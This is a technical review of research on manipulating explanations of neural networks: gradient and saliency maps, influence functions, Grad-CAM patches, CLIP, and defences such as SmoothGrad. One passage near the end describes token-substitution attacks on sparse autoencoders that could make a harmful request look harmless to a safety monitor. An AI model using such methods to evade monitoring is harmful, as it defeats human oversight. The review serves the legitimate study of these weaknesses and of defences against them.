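Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, a method that Koh and Liang proposed for neural networks in 2017. It explains a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most. The influence of a training image $z_i$ on a test image $z$ (each with its label) is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^T \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

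where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. This estimates how the loss on $z$ would change if $z_i$ had counted slightly more in training.

Only the first factor depends on the test image, so the attacker can compute the rest once. The attacker then takes one signed step, as in FGSM, to lower the combined influence of the three most influential training images. This attack works on ReLU networks because it differentiates once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the image, and that mixed derivative isn't generally zero.

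The test network was an Inception v3 with a new last layer, trained on 1,000 images to tell roses from sunflowers. On 200 test images with $\epsilon = 8$, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise of about the same size left a rank correlation of 0.8. In one case, the attack almost exactly reversed the ranking, with a correlation of −0.98. In another, the network became more confident that a sunflower was a sunflower, while the training images that supposedly explained this changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

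This attack requires more access than the others because its formula contains the gradients of individual training images and an average over the training set. An attacker with only the weights could not compute it exactly.

### Do the measures exaggerate the damage?

In the random baseline, noise at $\epsilon = 8$ left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place for all three methods, yet Ghorbani and colleagues noted that the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. A low score on this measure after an attack may therefore be weak evidence that the map looks different.

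*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection in detail. Top-k intersection compares maps pixel by pixel and ignores how far a highlighted pixel has moved. If a map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls from 100% to zero, although a person would read both maps the same way. Rank correlation has a similar problem, since it also compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other map.

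Their alternative counts a top pixel as preserved if the other map has a top pixel within $w$ pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. There are two versions, since one can look for old pixels near new ones or for new pixels near old ones. These are their results for integrated gradients on SqueezeNet and ImageNet, where I have added the scores that two unrelated sets of 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would get on a 227 × 227 image:

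| What happened to the image | Same pixel | Within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Centre-of-mass attack | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| (Two unrelated random sets) | 0.02 | about 0.6 |

The objection holds for random noise, where most of the pixels that seemed to drop out had a replacement close by. But it doesn't account for the effect of the attacks, which still removed most of the map when shifts of three pixels were allowed. The attacked maps scored lower than unrelated scattered pixels would, which suggests that their top pixels were clustered in a different part of the image.

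Even random noise can disrupt some methods. On another network, ResNet-50, it left LRP with an overlap of 0.10, and a tolerance of three pixels raised that only to about 0.25.

Kamath and colleagues have a stronger case on small images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pictures of clothing, the top-k attack reduced the plain overlap to 0.38, but allowing a shift of one pixel raised it to between 0.91 and 0.94, about the same as after random noise. However, this allowance is generous for such small images, because the 3 × 3 windows around 100 scattered pixels cover about two thirds of the picture.

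Their other proposal, to pick top pixels that are spaced apart so that they don't all come from one small region, has the same problem. With this change and a three-pixel allowance, the ImageNet score after the top-k attack rises to 0.73–0.75. But windows around 1,000 spaced-out pixels can cover most of the image, so two quite different maps could also score well.

Kamath and colleagues tried to attack their own measure directly and were surprised to find that the new attack did less damage than the original one. A failed attack is only weak evidence of stability, and they acknowledge that attacks on the new measure may need different ideas.

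They also asked people to compare maps of flower images before and after a perturbation, without telling them which was which. For two images altered by the top-k attack, they counted 70% and 81% of the answers as agreeing with their measure rather than with top-k intersection. For random noise, the figure was 94%. But they also counted an answer as agreeing with their measure if the participant said that both maps explained the image well "but are dissimilar", or preferred the map of the altered image. Those participants had noticed a difference, which top-k intersection had also measured. The survey therefore shows that people often find an attacked map plausible, but not that they find it unchanged. The sample may also have been very small, since the percentages match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers.

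Researchers still use the older measures. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) combines top-k intersection with Kendall's rank correlation (which compares the order of pairs of pixels) and the cosine of the angle between the two maps. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports top-k overlap at four thresholds, from the top 5% to 25% of features. Ghorbani and colleagues counted only the top 1,000 pixels, about 2% of an image.

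### Is the map at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the explanation methods were broken. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one particular image, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. The maps differ because that sensitivity has changed.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests of this kind measure the network's weakness but blame the attribution method for it. Two images may look alike to a person and get the same label while the network scores them quite differently. In an example from the workshop paper, the network labels both versions of a picture "hay", but with 66.2% confidence for one and 99.6% for the other. Kiourti and colleagues would compare maps only between images that are close to each other and whose scores for the predicted class differ by no more than a set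 amount. They train a separate image generator for each picture to produce such neighbours.

The test of this idea used a good and a poor network trained on each of three datasets. An existing sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last among the methods on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, though. The new measure is defined as the ℓ2 distance between maps, so unless the maps are rescaled, a method that outputs larger numbers will look less stable on any network. Their examples also allow the class score to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150.

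Whether the explanation method or the network is at fault matters to someone choosing between methods, but much less to a doctor looking at the highlighted part of a scan, because an attacker can move the highlight in either case.

### The same predictions with a different map

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, separated the two possibilities in another way, by changing the map while the network's behaviour stayed exactly the same. They added a constant vector $m$ to every image and corrected for it in the first layer. A unit there computes $w^T x + b$. If its bias becomes $b - w^T m$, then

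$$w^T(x + m) + (b - w^T m) = w^T x + b$$

so everything after that point is identical, including the predictions and the input gradient.

Suppose the score is $4x + 1$ for a single pixel with $x = 0.25$. The score is 2, and gradient × input gives the pixel an importance of $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. If we subtract 1 from every input and raise the bias to 5, the pixel becomes −0.75 and the score is still 2, but gradient × input now gives the pixel an importance of −3.

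Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on two versions of an MNIST network, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Raw gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but gradient × input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

They then worked backwards from a map they wanted. For a particular digit $\hat{x}$ and a desired map $\hat{s}$, they chose

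$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla_x f(\hat{x})} - \hat{x}$$

with the division done pixel by pixel, so that gradient × input would give exactly $\hat{s}$. The desired map was a hand-drawn cat. After they limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, a cat appeared in the explanations from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

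Unlike the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, this manipulation requires someone who can change both the network's biases and the way the images are encoded. The effect also depends partly on what zero represents. Zero is black when pixel values run from 0 to 1 but white when they run from −1 to 0, so a method that measures importance relative to zero compares the image with black in one case and white in the other. If the baseline for integrated gradients moves by the same $m$ as the images, the difference $x - x'$ stays the same and so does the map. The result is therefore more a warning about unstated baselines than evidence that the methods miscalculate, but a person who sees only the map can't tell which baseline produced it.

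### Measuring stability without gradients

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, wanted to include LIME and SHAP, which need only a model's outputs. They measured how much an explanation $g$ can change relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

The largest ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input, taken over nearby inputs, is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. If two inputs differ by 0.1 and their explanations by 0.5, the ratio is 5. Most of the explanation methods could not be differentiated from end to end, so the search for the maximum was done with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide which input to try next. The search was limited to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.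 It needs no second derivatives, so the network's ReLUs do not have to be replaced with softplus.

On MNIST, small perturbations significantly affected every method, especially LIME. Methods that query the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than gradient methods. Sampling noise may account for part of this instability, because LIME and SHAP use random samples and can produce slightly different explanations for the same input. Dividing even a slight difference between explanations by a very small distance between inputs gives a large ratio.

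Their clearest example is a photograph of a bull mastiff. The search found a nearly indistinguishable copy with a very different gradient map. A ResNet put both images in the same class with almost the same probability, 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, so a change in the network's confidence can't explain the difference between the maps. Because the images were so large, they could run the search on only a few, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

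*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) later connected this kind of stability to the model itself. Its theoretical results imply that models whose output changes smoothly near an input tend to have steadier explanations there. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it describes. Suppose a classifier relies partly on background noise, which differs from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the map, even if that makes the map change between images. Someone using the classifier to learn about the objects in the pictures needs a map that leaves the noise out. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that, for this second purpose, the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

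## Can an attacker choose what the explanation shows?

Ghorbani and colleagues could move an explanation map's highlights onto a cloud, but they didn't control the rest of the map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered an image so that its entire map matched one they had chosen. In their opening example, the altered image's map shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

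The attack looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h_t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation map, $h_t$ is the map the attacker wants, and $g$ is the network's output, the full list of class probabilities. The first term measures how far the map is from the target. The second measures how far the output has moved from the original, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. Keeping every probability the same is stricter than what Ghorbani and colleagues required, which was only that the predicted class stay the same.

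Suppose the search had only three images to choose from:

| Image | Map error | Output error | Loss, γ = 0.1 | Loss, γ = 10 | Loss, γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| Compromise | 1 | 0.01 | 1.001 | **1.1** | 11 |
| Best map | 0.1 | 4 | **0.5** | 40.1 | 4,000.1 |

If $\gamma$ is too small, the search can change the output a lot to improve the map, and the prediction may flip. If $\gamma$ is too large, any change to the image raises the weighted output error more than it lowers the map error, so the image and its map stay as they were. Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied the map error by $10^{11}$ and the output error by $10^6$ in their main experiments. The map error needs the bigger multiplier because they scaled each map to sum to one, so the average pixel in a 224 × 224 map has a value of about 0.00002.

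Nothing in this loss limits the size of the perturbation. The search takes small gradient steps away from the original image and clips pixels to their valid range, and it turns out that a suitable image lies close by. This makes the attack hard to compare with attacks that have a stated budget $\epsilon$. (As in the earlier attack, softplus replaces ReLU during the search, and the test uses the original network.)

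### Six methods, one hundred images each

For each run, Dombrowski and colleagues drew two random ImageNet images, computed the explanation map of the first, and perturbed the second until its map matched. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods on a pretrained VGG-16 classifier. The methods were gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network. In the main text they mention a few thousand steps per image, but in the supplement they list 1,500 for five of the methods and 500 for integrated gradients.

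Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was on the order of $10^{-3}$. The new maps closely resembled their targets on three similarity measures. The only evidence that people would not notice the changes to the images comes from the same measures and the researchers' own inspection. The attack also worked on PatternAttribution, the one method that Kindermans and colleagues could not manipulate into showing a cat by shifting the inputs.

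Dombrowski and colleagues got comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, but they tested only the gradient method on these networks. On CIFAR-10 they attacked only LRP and showed two example images, so the evidence for a second dataset is limited.

Noppel and Wressnegger point out that some target maps, such as one that gives every feature zero, may be impossible to produce. Integrated gradients can't produce an all-zero map unless the image and the baseline have the same score, because its attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness.

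### What each kind of attack is for

Noppel and Wressnegger give names to their three types of explanation attack, and each serves a different purpose:

| Type | Prediction | Explanation | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | kept | altered | a correct answer looks suspect, or an analyst looks in the wrong place |
| Explanation-preserving | altered | kept | a wrong answer passes a human check |
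| Dual | altered | altered | a wrong answer comes with a reason the attacker picked |

Attacks on explanations also differ in how precisely the attacker specifies the new map. The top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues is untargeted, since any map far from the original counts as success, while the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues is targeted. Semi-targeted attacks fall in between, deriving a different target from each image's original map, for example by inverting it or removing the highlight from one spot.

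A prediction-preserving attack can do harm even though the answer is still right. For example, a radiologist who sees a correct diagnosis of pneumonia with the highlight outside the lungs may reject the diagnosis. An attacker who wants the system to give a wrong answer needs one of the other two types of attack.

### A wrong class with a normal map

An ordinary adversarial image often has a strange-looking saliency map, which a human reviewer could spot. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, set out to remove this warning sign. Their attack, ADV², minimises

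$$L(x', t) + \lambda\,\|h(x') - h_t\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The objective is similar to that of Dombrowski and colleagues, except that the output term now moves the image towards a wrong class $t$. The attack is explanation-preserving if $h_t$ is the original image's map, and dual if it is some other map. The search uses PGD, adjusted for each explanation method.

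Zhang and colleagues attacked four explanation methods that work in different ways. The first uses the simple gradient. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, computes its map from the last convolutional layer. MASK searches for the smallest part of the image whose removal lowers the score, and RTS trains a separate network to produce the map. They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images for each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

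With the original map as the target, 96% to 100% of the images reached the chosen wrong class, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. Plain PGD reached 100%, so controlling the map lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points. These rates measure only the class. The average distance between the attacked images' maps and the original maps was more than 60% smaller than under PGD. The overlap between the highlighted areas (the shared area divided by the combined area) was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS.

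To find out how freely they could choose, Zhang and colleagues then picked a random wrong class and a random patch for the map to highlight. These are the results on ResNet-50, with average distances per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Reached the chosen class | Distance to the chosen map | Distance to the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
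| MASK | 99% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.07 | 0.49 |

An attacker can control CAM and RTS almost completely. Gradient maps moved much less clearly towards the target and were also the hardest to keep unchanged in the first experiment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack relies on the gradient to change the prediction, so it can't easily keep the gradient unchanged. They support this with a bound for integrated gradients. If an attack raises a class's probability by 0.8, completeness requires the attributions for that class to change by at least 0.8 in total. But a user normally sees the map for whichever class the network predicts. If the network is 90% sure of "cat" before the attack and 90% sure of "dog" after it, the two maps can have the same sum, and the bound allows them to look alike. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound may be too loose to prevent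 attacks.

The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion. The overlap with the original maps was above 0.62 for all four explanation methods, so a doctor checking whether the network had used the lesion would have seen nothing wrong.

### A patch that the heat map misses

When an attack changes pixels all over an image, nobody can be certain what the new explanation map should show. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) avoided this problem by changing only one corner. Their patch measures 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and its pixels can take any value. If the prediction changes from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", the patch must have caused the change, so a map that explains "soccer ball" should highlight the patch.

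Grad-CAM does highlight an ordinary adversarial patch, so Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty for this:

$$L(x', t) + \lambda \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{patch}} \hat{h}_i(x')$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the Grad-CAM map for the target class, scaled to sum to one. A map spread evenly over the image would put 8.2% of its total inside the patch.

| Network | Ordinary patch: reached target | Highlight in patch | Hidden patch: reached target | Highlight in patch |
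|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (50,000 images) | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 (5,000 images) | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 (5,000 images) | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Hiding the patch from the explanation lowered the attack's success rate, most of all on VGG-19. When any wrong class counted as a success, the attack on VGG-19 almost always succeeded, and only 2.6% of the explanation's highlight fell on the patch.

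An unusually dark corner in the map could reveal the patch, so Subramanya and colleagues made another version that evened out the map by pushing the highlight towards a different corner. This version made the network predict the target class on 83.5% of images, with 15% of the highlight in the patch. They also attacked GAIN, a network trained partly with supervision on where its Grad-CAM maps should point. The hidden patch succeeded on 94.7% of images and received 3.2% of the highlight.

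An attacker can reuse one patch on many images. On GAIN, a single patch per target class worked on images it had not been fitted to. It succeeded at least 84% of the time for 19 of the 20 classes, and 34.3% of the time for the other class, "cow". The patch never received more than 3.7% of the highlight.

This is stronger evidence against Grad-CAM than the earlier attacks were against gradient maps. A gradient map that changes after an attack may still describe the network's sensitivity correctly, but here Grad-CAM failed to highlight the patch that caused the error. The patch is necessary for the prediction, and a reviewer looking for the cause would have missed it. A defender could argue that Grad-CAM shows what supports the class now, not what changed since the original image, and that other parts of the image may also support "soccer ball", but the reviewer would still not have found the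 cause.

### Can explanations still expose an attack?

Some defences use explanations to find what is wrong with an image. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes blocking out the region that the explanation map highlights most, because a trigger (a pattern that a tampered model has been trained to respond to) tends to appear there. A patch that the map does not highlight would presumably survive this step. Noppel and Wressnegger expect that attackers who know how to manipulate explanations will easily evade such detectors.

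Using several explanation methods at once is more promising, because a disguise made for one often fails on another. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the maps of attacked images differed from the originals. Images disguised for CAM differed by 0.05 on CAM but by 0.18 on MASK, where plain PGD images differed by 0.28. On gradient maps, images disguised for any of the other three methods differed about as much as PGD images did.

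The patches of Subramanya and colleagues show the same weakness, although the researchers present the result as successful transfer. They tested their Grad-CAM patches with a method that slides a small black box over the image and records how far the score drops. The patch received 31.6% of the highlight, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary patch. The lower share is better for the attacker, but it is still almost four times the patch's share of the image area.

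Neither result shows what would happen if the attacker knew about all the methods in use. The obvious attack would add a term to the loss for each method, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later work. They did adapt their attack to feature squeezing, a detector that compares the predictions for an image and a simplified copy. When the copies were smoothed over 3 × 3 pixels, the detector caught about 99% of the images from the original attack, but only 16.5% of those from the adapted attack on MASK and 3.4% of those from the adapted attack on RTS. The adapted attack's maps looked about as normal as the original's.

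Zhang and colleagues also retrained RTS to give clearly different maps for attacked images, after which their attack could no longer make those maps look normal. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that fixes of this kind can help other attackers. Forcing maps to stay the same under small input changes helps an attacker who wants to alter the class and keep the map. Requiring the map to change whenever the class does helps an attacker who wants any different map, so a defender has to decide which attacker to expect.

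### Vision transformers and language models

Most of these experiments used convolutional image classifiers, but later attacks targeted other models. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's vision transformer splits the image into patches, and a common explanation shows how well each patch matches a word. The attack, X-Shift, makes the patches match a word the attacker chose, such as "ground", while the image as a whole still matches "bench".

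They tested three sizes of CLIP. These are the overlaps between the top patches before and after the attack. I have converted them into the share of top patches that stayed in place, assuming equally many in both maps:

| Dataset | Overlap (shared ÷ combined) | Top patches still in place |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 | 62% to 71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 | 71% to 76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 | 84% to 93% |

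Babadi and Karimipour's attack moved part of the map on ImageNet and rather little of it on Flickr30k, far less control than Zhang and colleagues had over CAM. No probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but that is weak evidence that the predictions stayed the same. If Babadi and Karimipour computed probabilities as they did in their loss, without the scaling factor that CLIP uses in training, the probabilities for 1,000 classes would all be close to 0.001 whatever the image showed. Every step of the attack uses the gradient with respect to the image, so in practice the attacker needs white-box access or a copy of the model, although Babadi and Karimipour call the attack "grey-box" and write that it needs no access to the model's parameters.

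Gradient-based attacks are harder on text because a word can't change by a small fraction. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) cites a 2022 attack by Ivankay and colleagues that rewords a text without altering its meaning, so that the classifier's output stays the same but the explanation attributes it to different words. In *AdvChar* (2025), Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues tested an attack on seven text models and three explanation methods. Changing an average of two characters per text significantly reduced the models' accuracy.

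For large language models, the most detailed evidence concerns sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a short list of active features, each ideally standing for a concept people can understand. They explain the model's internal state rather than a single prediction, and researchers hope to use them to monitor models for harmful content. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tried to change the list of active features by replacing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word).

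In the targeted version, the attacker has a text $x_1$ and wants its features to resemble those of an unrelated text $x_2$. The attack runs as follows:

1. Compute how a smooth measure of the difference between the two sets of features would respond to a change in each token.
2. Use these gradients to pick a batch of promising replacements.
3. Run the model on each candidate and count how many of its top features match those of $x_2$.
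4. Keep the best candidate and repeat.

Li and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with up to 9 billion parameters. For each combination of model, autoencoder and dataset, they used 200 pairs of texts that initially shared few features. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap in features. In most settings, the attack changed the features while barely changing the language model's own activity. One dataset paired harmful requests with harmless ones, so an attacker could use the method to make a harmful request look less harmful to a monitor.

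Li and colleagues assume that a small edit means a small change in meaning, which isn't always true for texts of 5 to 30 tokens, where one token can change the meaning. If someone replaces "poison" with "paint", the list of concepts should change. The small change in the model's own activity is better evidence that the autoencoder is at fault, because it suggests that the model processed the two texts in nearly the same way even though the explanation changed.

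## Why can an explanation change while the prediction stays the same, and can this be prevented?

Take a model with two inputs and the output

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01 \sin(100\, x_2)$$

The second term is a ripple that never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, so the output is almost the same as $x_1$. But the slope of the ripple is $\cos(100\,x_2)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. A gradient map, scaled so that the absolute values sum to one, gives the two features these shares of the importance:

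| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Gradient | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 50%, 50% |
| 0 | 0.0157 | 0.01 | (1, 0) | 100%, 0% |
| −0.01 | 0.0157 | 0 | (1, 0) | 100%, 0% |

Moving $x_2$ by 0.0157 changes the output by only 0.01 but cuts the second feature's share from 50% to zero. If we also lower $x_1$ by 0.01, the output doesn't change at all.

A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $k$ has slopes of up to $ak$, and those slopes change at a rate of up to $ak^2$. Here the height is 0.01, the maximum slope is 1, and the slope changes at a rate of up to 100. If the ripple were ten times lower and ten times as frequent, its slopes would be just as steep, but an attacker would need to move the input only a tenth as far. Ordinary training compares a network's outputs with the correct labels, so it does little to remove ripples this small.

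### The Hessian and the number of pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues analysed the effect with the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the class score. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation,

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model is immune to this kind of attack. If $S = w^T x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and the Hessian is zero, so no perturbation can change the map.

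The approximation holds only over distances where the Hessian hardly changes. In the example, the only Hessian entry that isn't always zero is $-100 \sin(100\,x_2)$. At $x_2 = 0$ this entry is also zero, so the formula wrongly predicts that the map will stay the same. Halfway along, at $x_2 = 0.00785$, the entry is −70.7, and the formula predicts that the slope will fall by 0.56 over the second half of the move. It actually falls by 0.71. An attack that recomputes its direction after every small step avoids most of this error.

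To show why the number of pixels matters, Ghorbani and colleagues used the simplest non-linear model, $S = q(w^T x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. The relative change in the importance of any feature is

$$\frac{q''(w^T x)}{q'(w^T x)}\; w^T\delta$$

As in the linear argument for FGSM, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\epsilon$ maximizes $w^T\delta$ by choosing $\delta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which gives $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that training keeps the ℓ2 length of $w$ roughly fixed. If that length is 1 and all the weights are equal in size, $\|w\|_1 = \sqrt{d}$. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224×224 colour image, so the same budget per pixel has seven times the effect on the larger image. If a few weights dominate, $\|w\|_1$ is smaller and so is the effect.

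However, this model explains less than it seems to, because every feature's importance changes by the same factor. A gradient of (3, 1) might become (6, 2), but the shares would still be 75% and 25%. Ghorbani and colleagues scaled their maps to sum to one, so such a map wouldn't change. In this model, the best direction for changing the gradient is also the best for changing the score, so an attacker couldn't easily change one without the other.

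Both problems disappear in a network with several hidden units, $S = \sum_j v_j\, q(w_j^T x)$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j\, q'(w_j^T x)\, w_j$$

Each unit adds its own pattern $w_j$ to the map, and the pattern's strength depends on the slope of $q$ at that unit. An attacker can push one unit along a sharp bend in $q$, so that its pattern fades or grows while the others stay the same. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that when the patterns are at right angles to each other, the perturbation that changes the map most follows the pattern of a single unit, while the direction that changes the score fastest is a mixture of all the patterns.

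They also measured the angle between these two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that the directions can be orthogonal. Two unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so this result is not very surprising, but it is enough to let an attacker change the map while keeping the score.

### A limit on how far the map can turn

Dombrowski and colleagues described the same effect geometrically. Inputs with the same output for the predicted class form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to move along the surface, and the gradient changes direction only where the surface bends. Curvature measures how much the perpendicular turns per unit of distance, so a circle of radius 0.01 has a curvature of 100.

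Their theorem concerns networks that use softplus with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

When $\beta = 1$, the slope of this function rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between $z = -2$ and $z = 2$. When $\beta = 100$, the same rise happens between $z = -0.02$ and $z = 0.02$. As $\beta$ grows, the curve approaches ReLU, whose slope jumps.

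Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby points on the same surface. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $p$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires that the part of the surface inside a small ball around $p$ be connected and that the length of the gradient there stay above some positive number.

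The first inequality also applies to the opening example, even though that example isn't a softplus network. Between the first and third rows of the table, the path along the surface is 0.0191 long and the largest curvature is 100, so $n$ can change by at most 1.91. The actual change is 0.77, a turn of 45 degrees.

This is an upper bound, and an attacker may not be able to change the explanation by that much. Two vectors of length 1 never differ by more than 2, so the bound is useless once $\beta C d_g$ exceeds 2. It places no limit on a ReLU network, where $\beta$ would be infinite. The path along a strongly curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so a small change to the pixels doesn't guarantee a small bound. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that a smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound, which is weaker than their claim that it "provably" makes explanations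 more robust.

The theorem also covers only the gradient method. Taking absolute values can't increase the distance between two maps, so the bound still holds when they are taken. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which also depends on the activity of a hidden layer. For LRP and the other propagation methods, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on experiments.

### A correct derivative can still mislead

Like Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the network rather than the explanation map. They attribute it to the large curvature of the network's output function.

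In the opening example, the gradient is correct. At $x_2 = 0$, a tiny increase in either feature raises the output equally fast, and at $x_2 = 0.0157$ only $x_1$ has an effect. But according to Sarpong and Commey, people who use an attribution want to know which features mattered, and by how much. If both features range from 0 to 1, $x_1$ can change the output by 1 and $x_2$ by at most 0.02. A user would expect shares of about 98% and 2%, so the 50% given to each feature at $x_2 = 0$ is badly misleading.

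Integrated gradients does better here. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives the second feature 0% of the credit at (1, 0) and 1% at (1, 0.0157), because it adds up the slopes along the path and the ripple mostly cancels out. This works so well because the two features don't interact. Features in image classifiers do interact, and both groups changed integrated gradients maps without changing the prediction.

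Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two attribution methods is correct usually comes down to which assumptions one prefers. This can explain why two methods disagree about one image, but not why one method, using the same assumptions, gives different maps for two scans that nobody can tell apart. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

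The network's curvature makes the explanation map unstable, and presenting a local slope as the reason for a diagnosis misleads the doctor. A defender can therefore change either the explanation or the network.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, almost removes the ripple from the example. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to $x_2$, the average slope of the ripple at $x_2 = 0$ falls from 1 to 0.011. The second feature's share is then 1.1% at $x_2 = 0$ and still zero at $x_2 = 0.0157$, so the attack has almost no effect.

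Dombrowski and colleagues proposed β-smoothing, which keeps the network's weights but computes the explanation on a copy in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces every ReLU. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. β-smoothing takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and softplus smoothing are equivalent for a network with a single ReLU unit if the noise has a particular bell-like distribution. If 73% of the noisy copies of the input activate the unit, SmoothGrad's average slope is 0.73, and softplus with the matching $\beta$ has the same slope. For deeper networks, they observed only that the two methods' maps look similar.

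As they lowered $\beta$, the original maps reappeared on manipulated images for all six explanation methods they tested. But those images came from attacks on the unsmoothed maps, so this shows little about an attacker who expects smoothing. They therefore also attacked both smoothed methods directly. The resulting maps matched the attacker's target much less closely than when they attacked the plain gradient, and the two methods resisted the attack about equally well. This test was adaptive, but it measured how well an attacker can impose a chosen map, which is harder than producing any wrong map.

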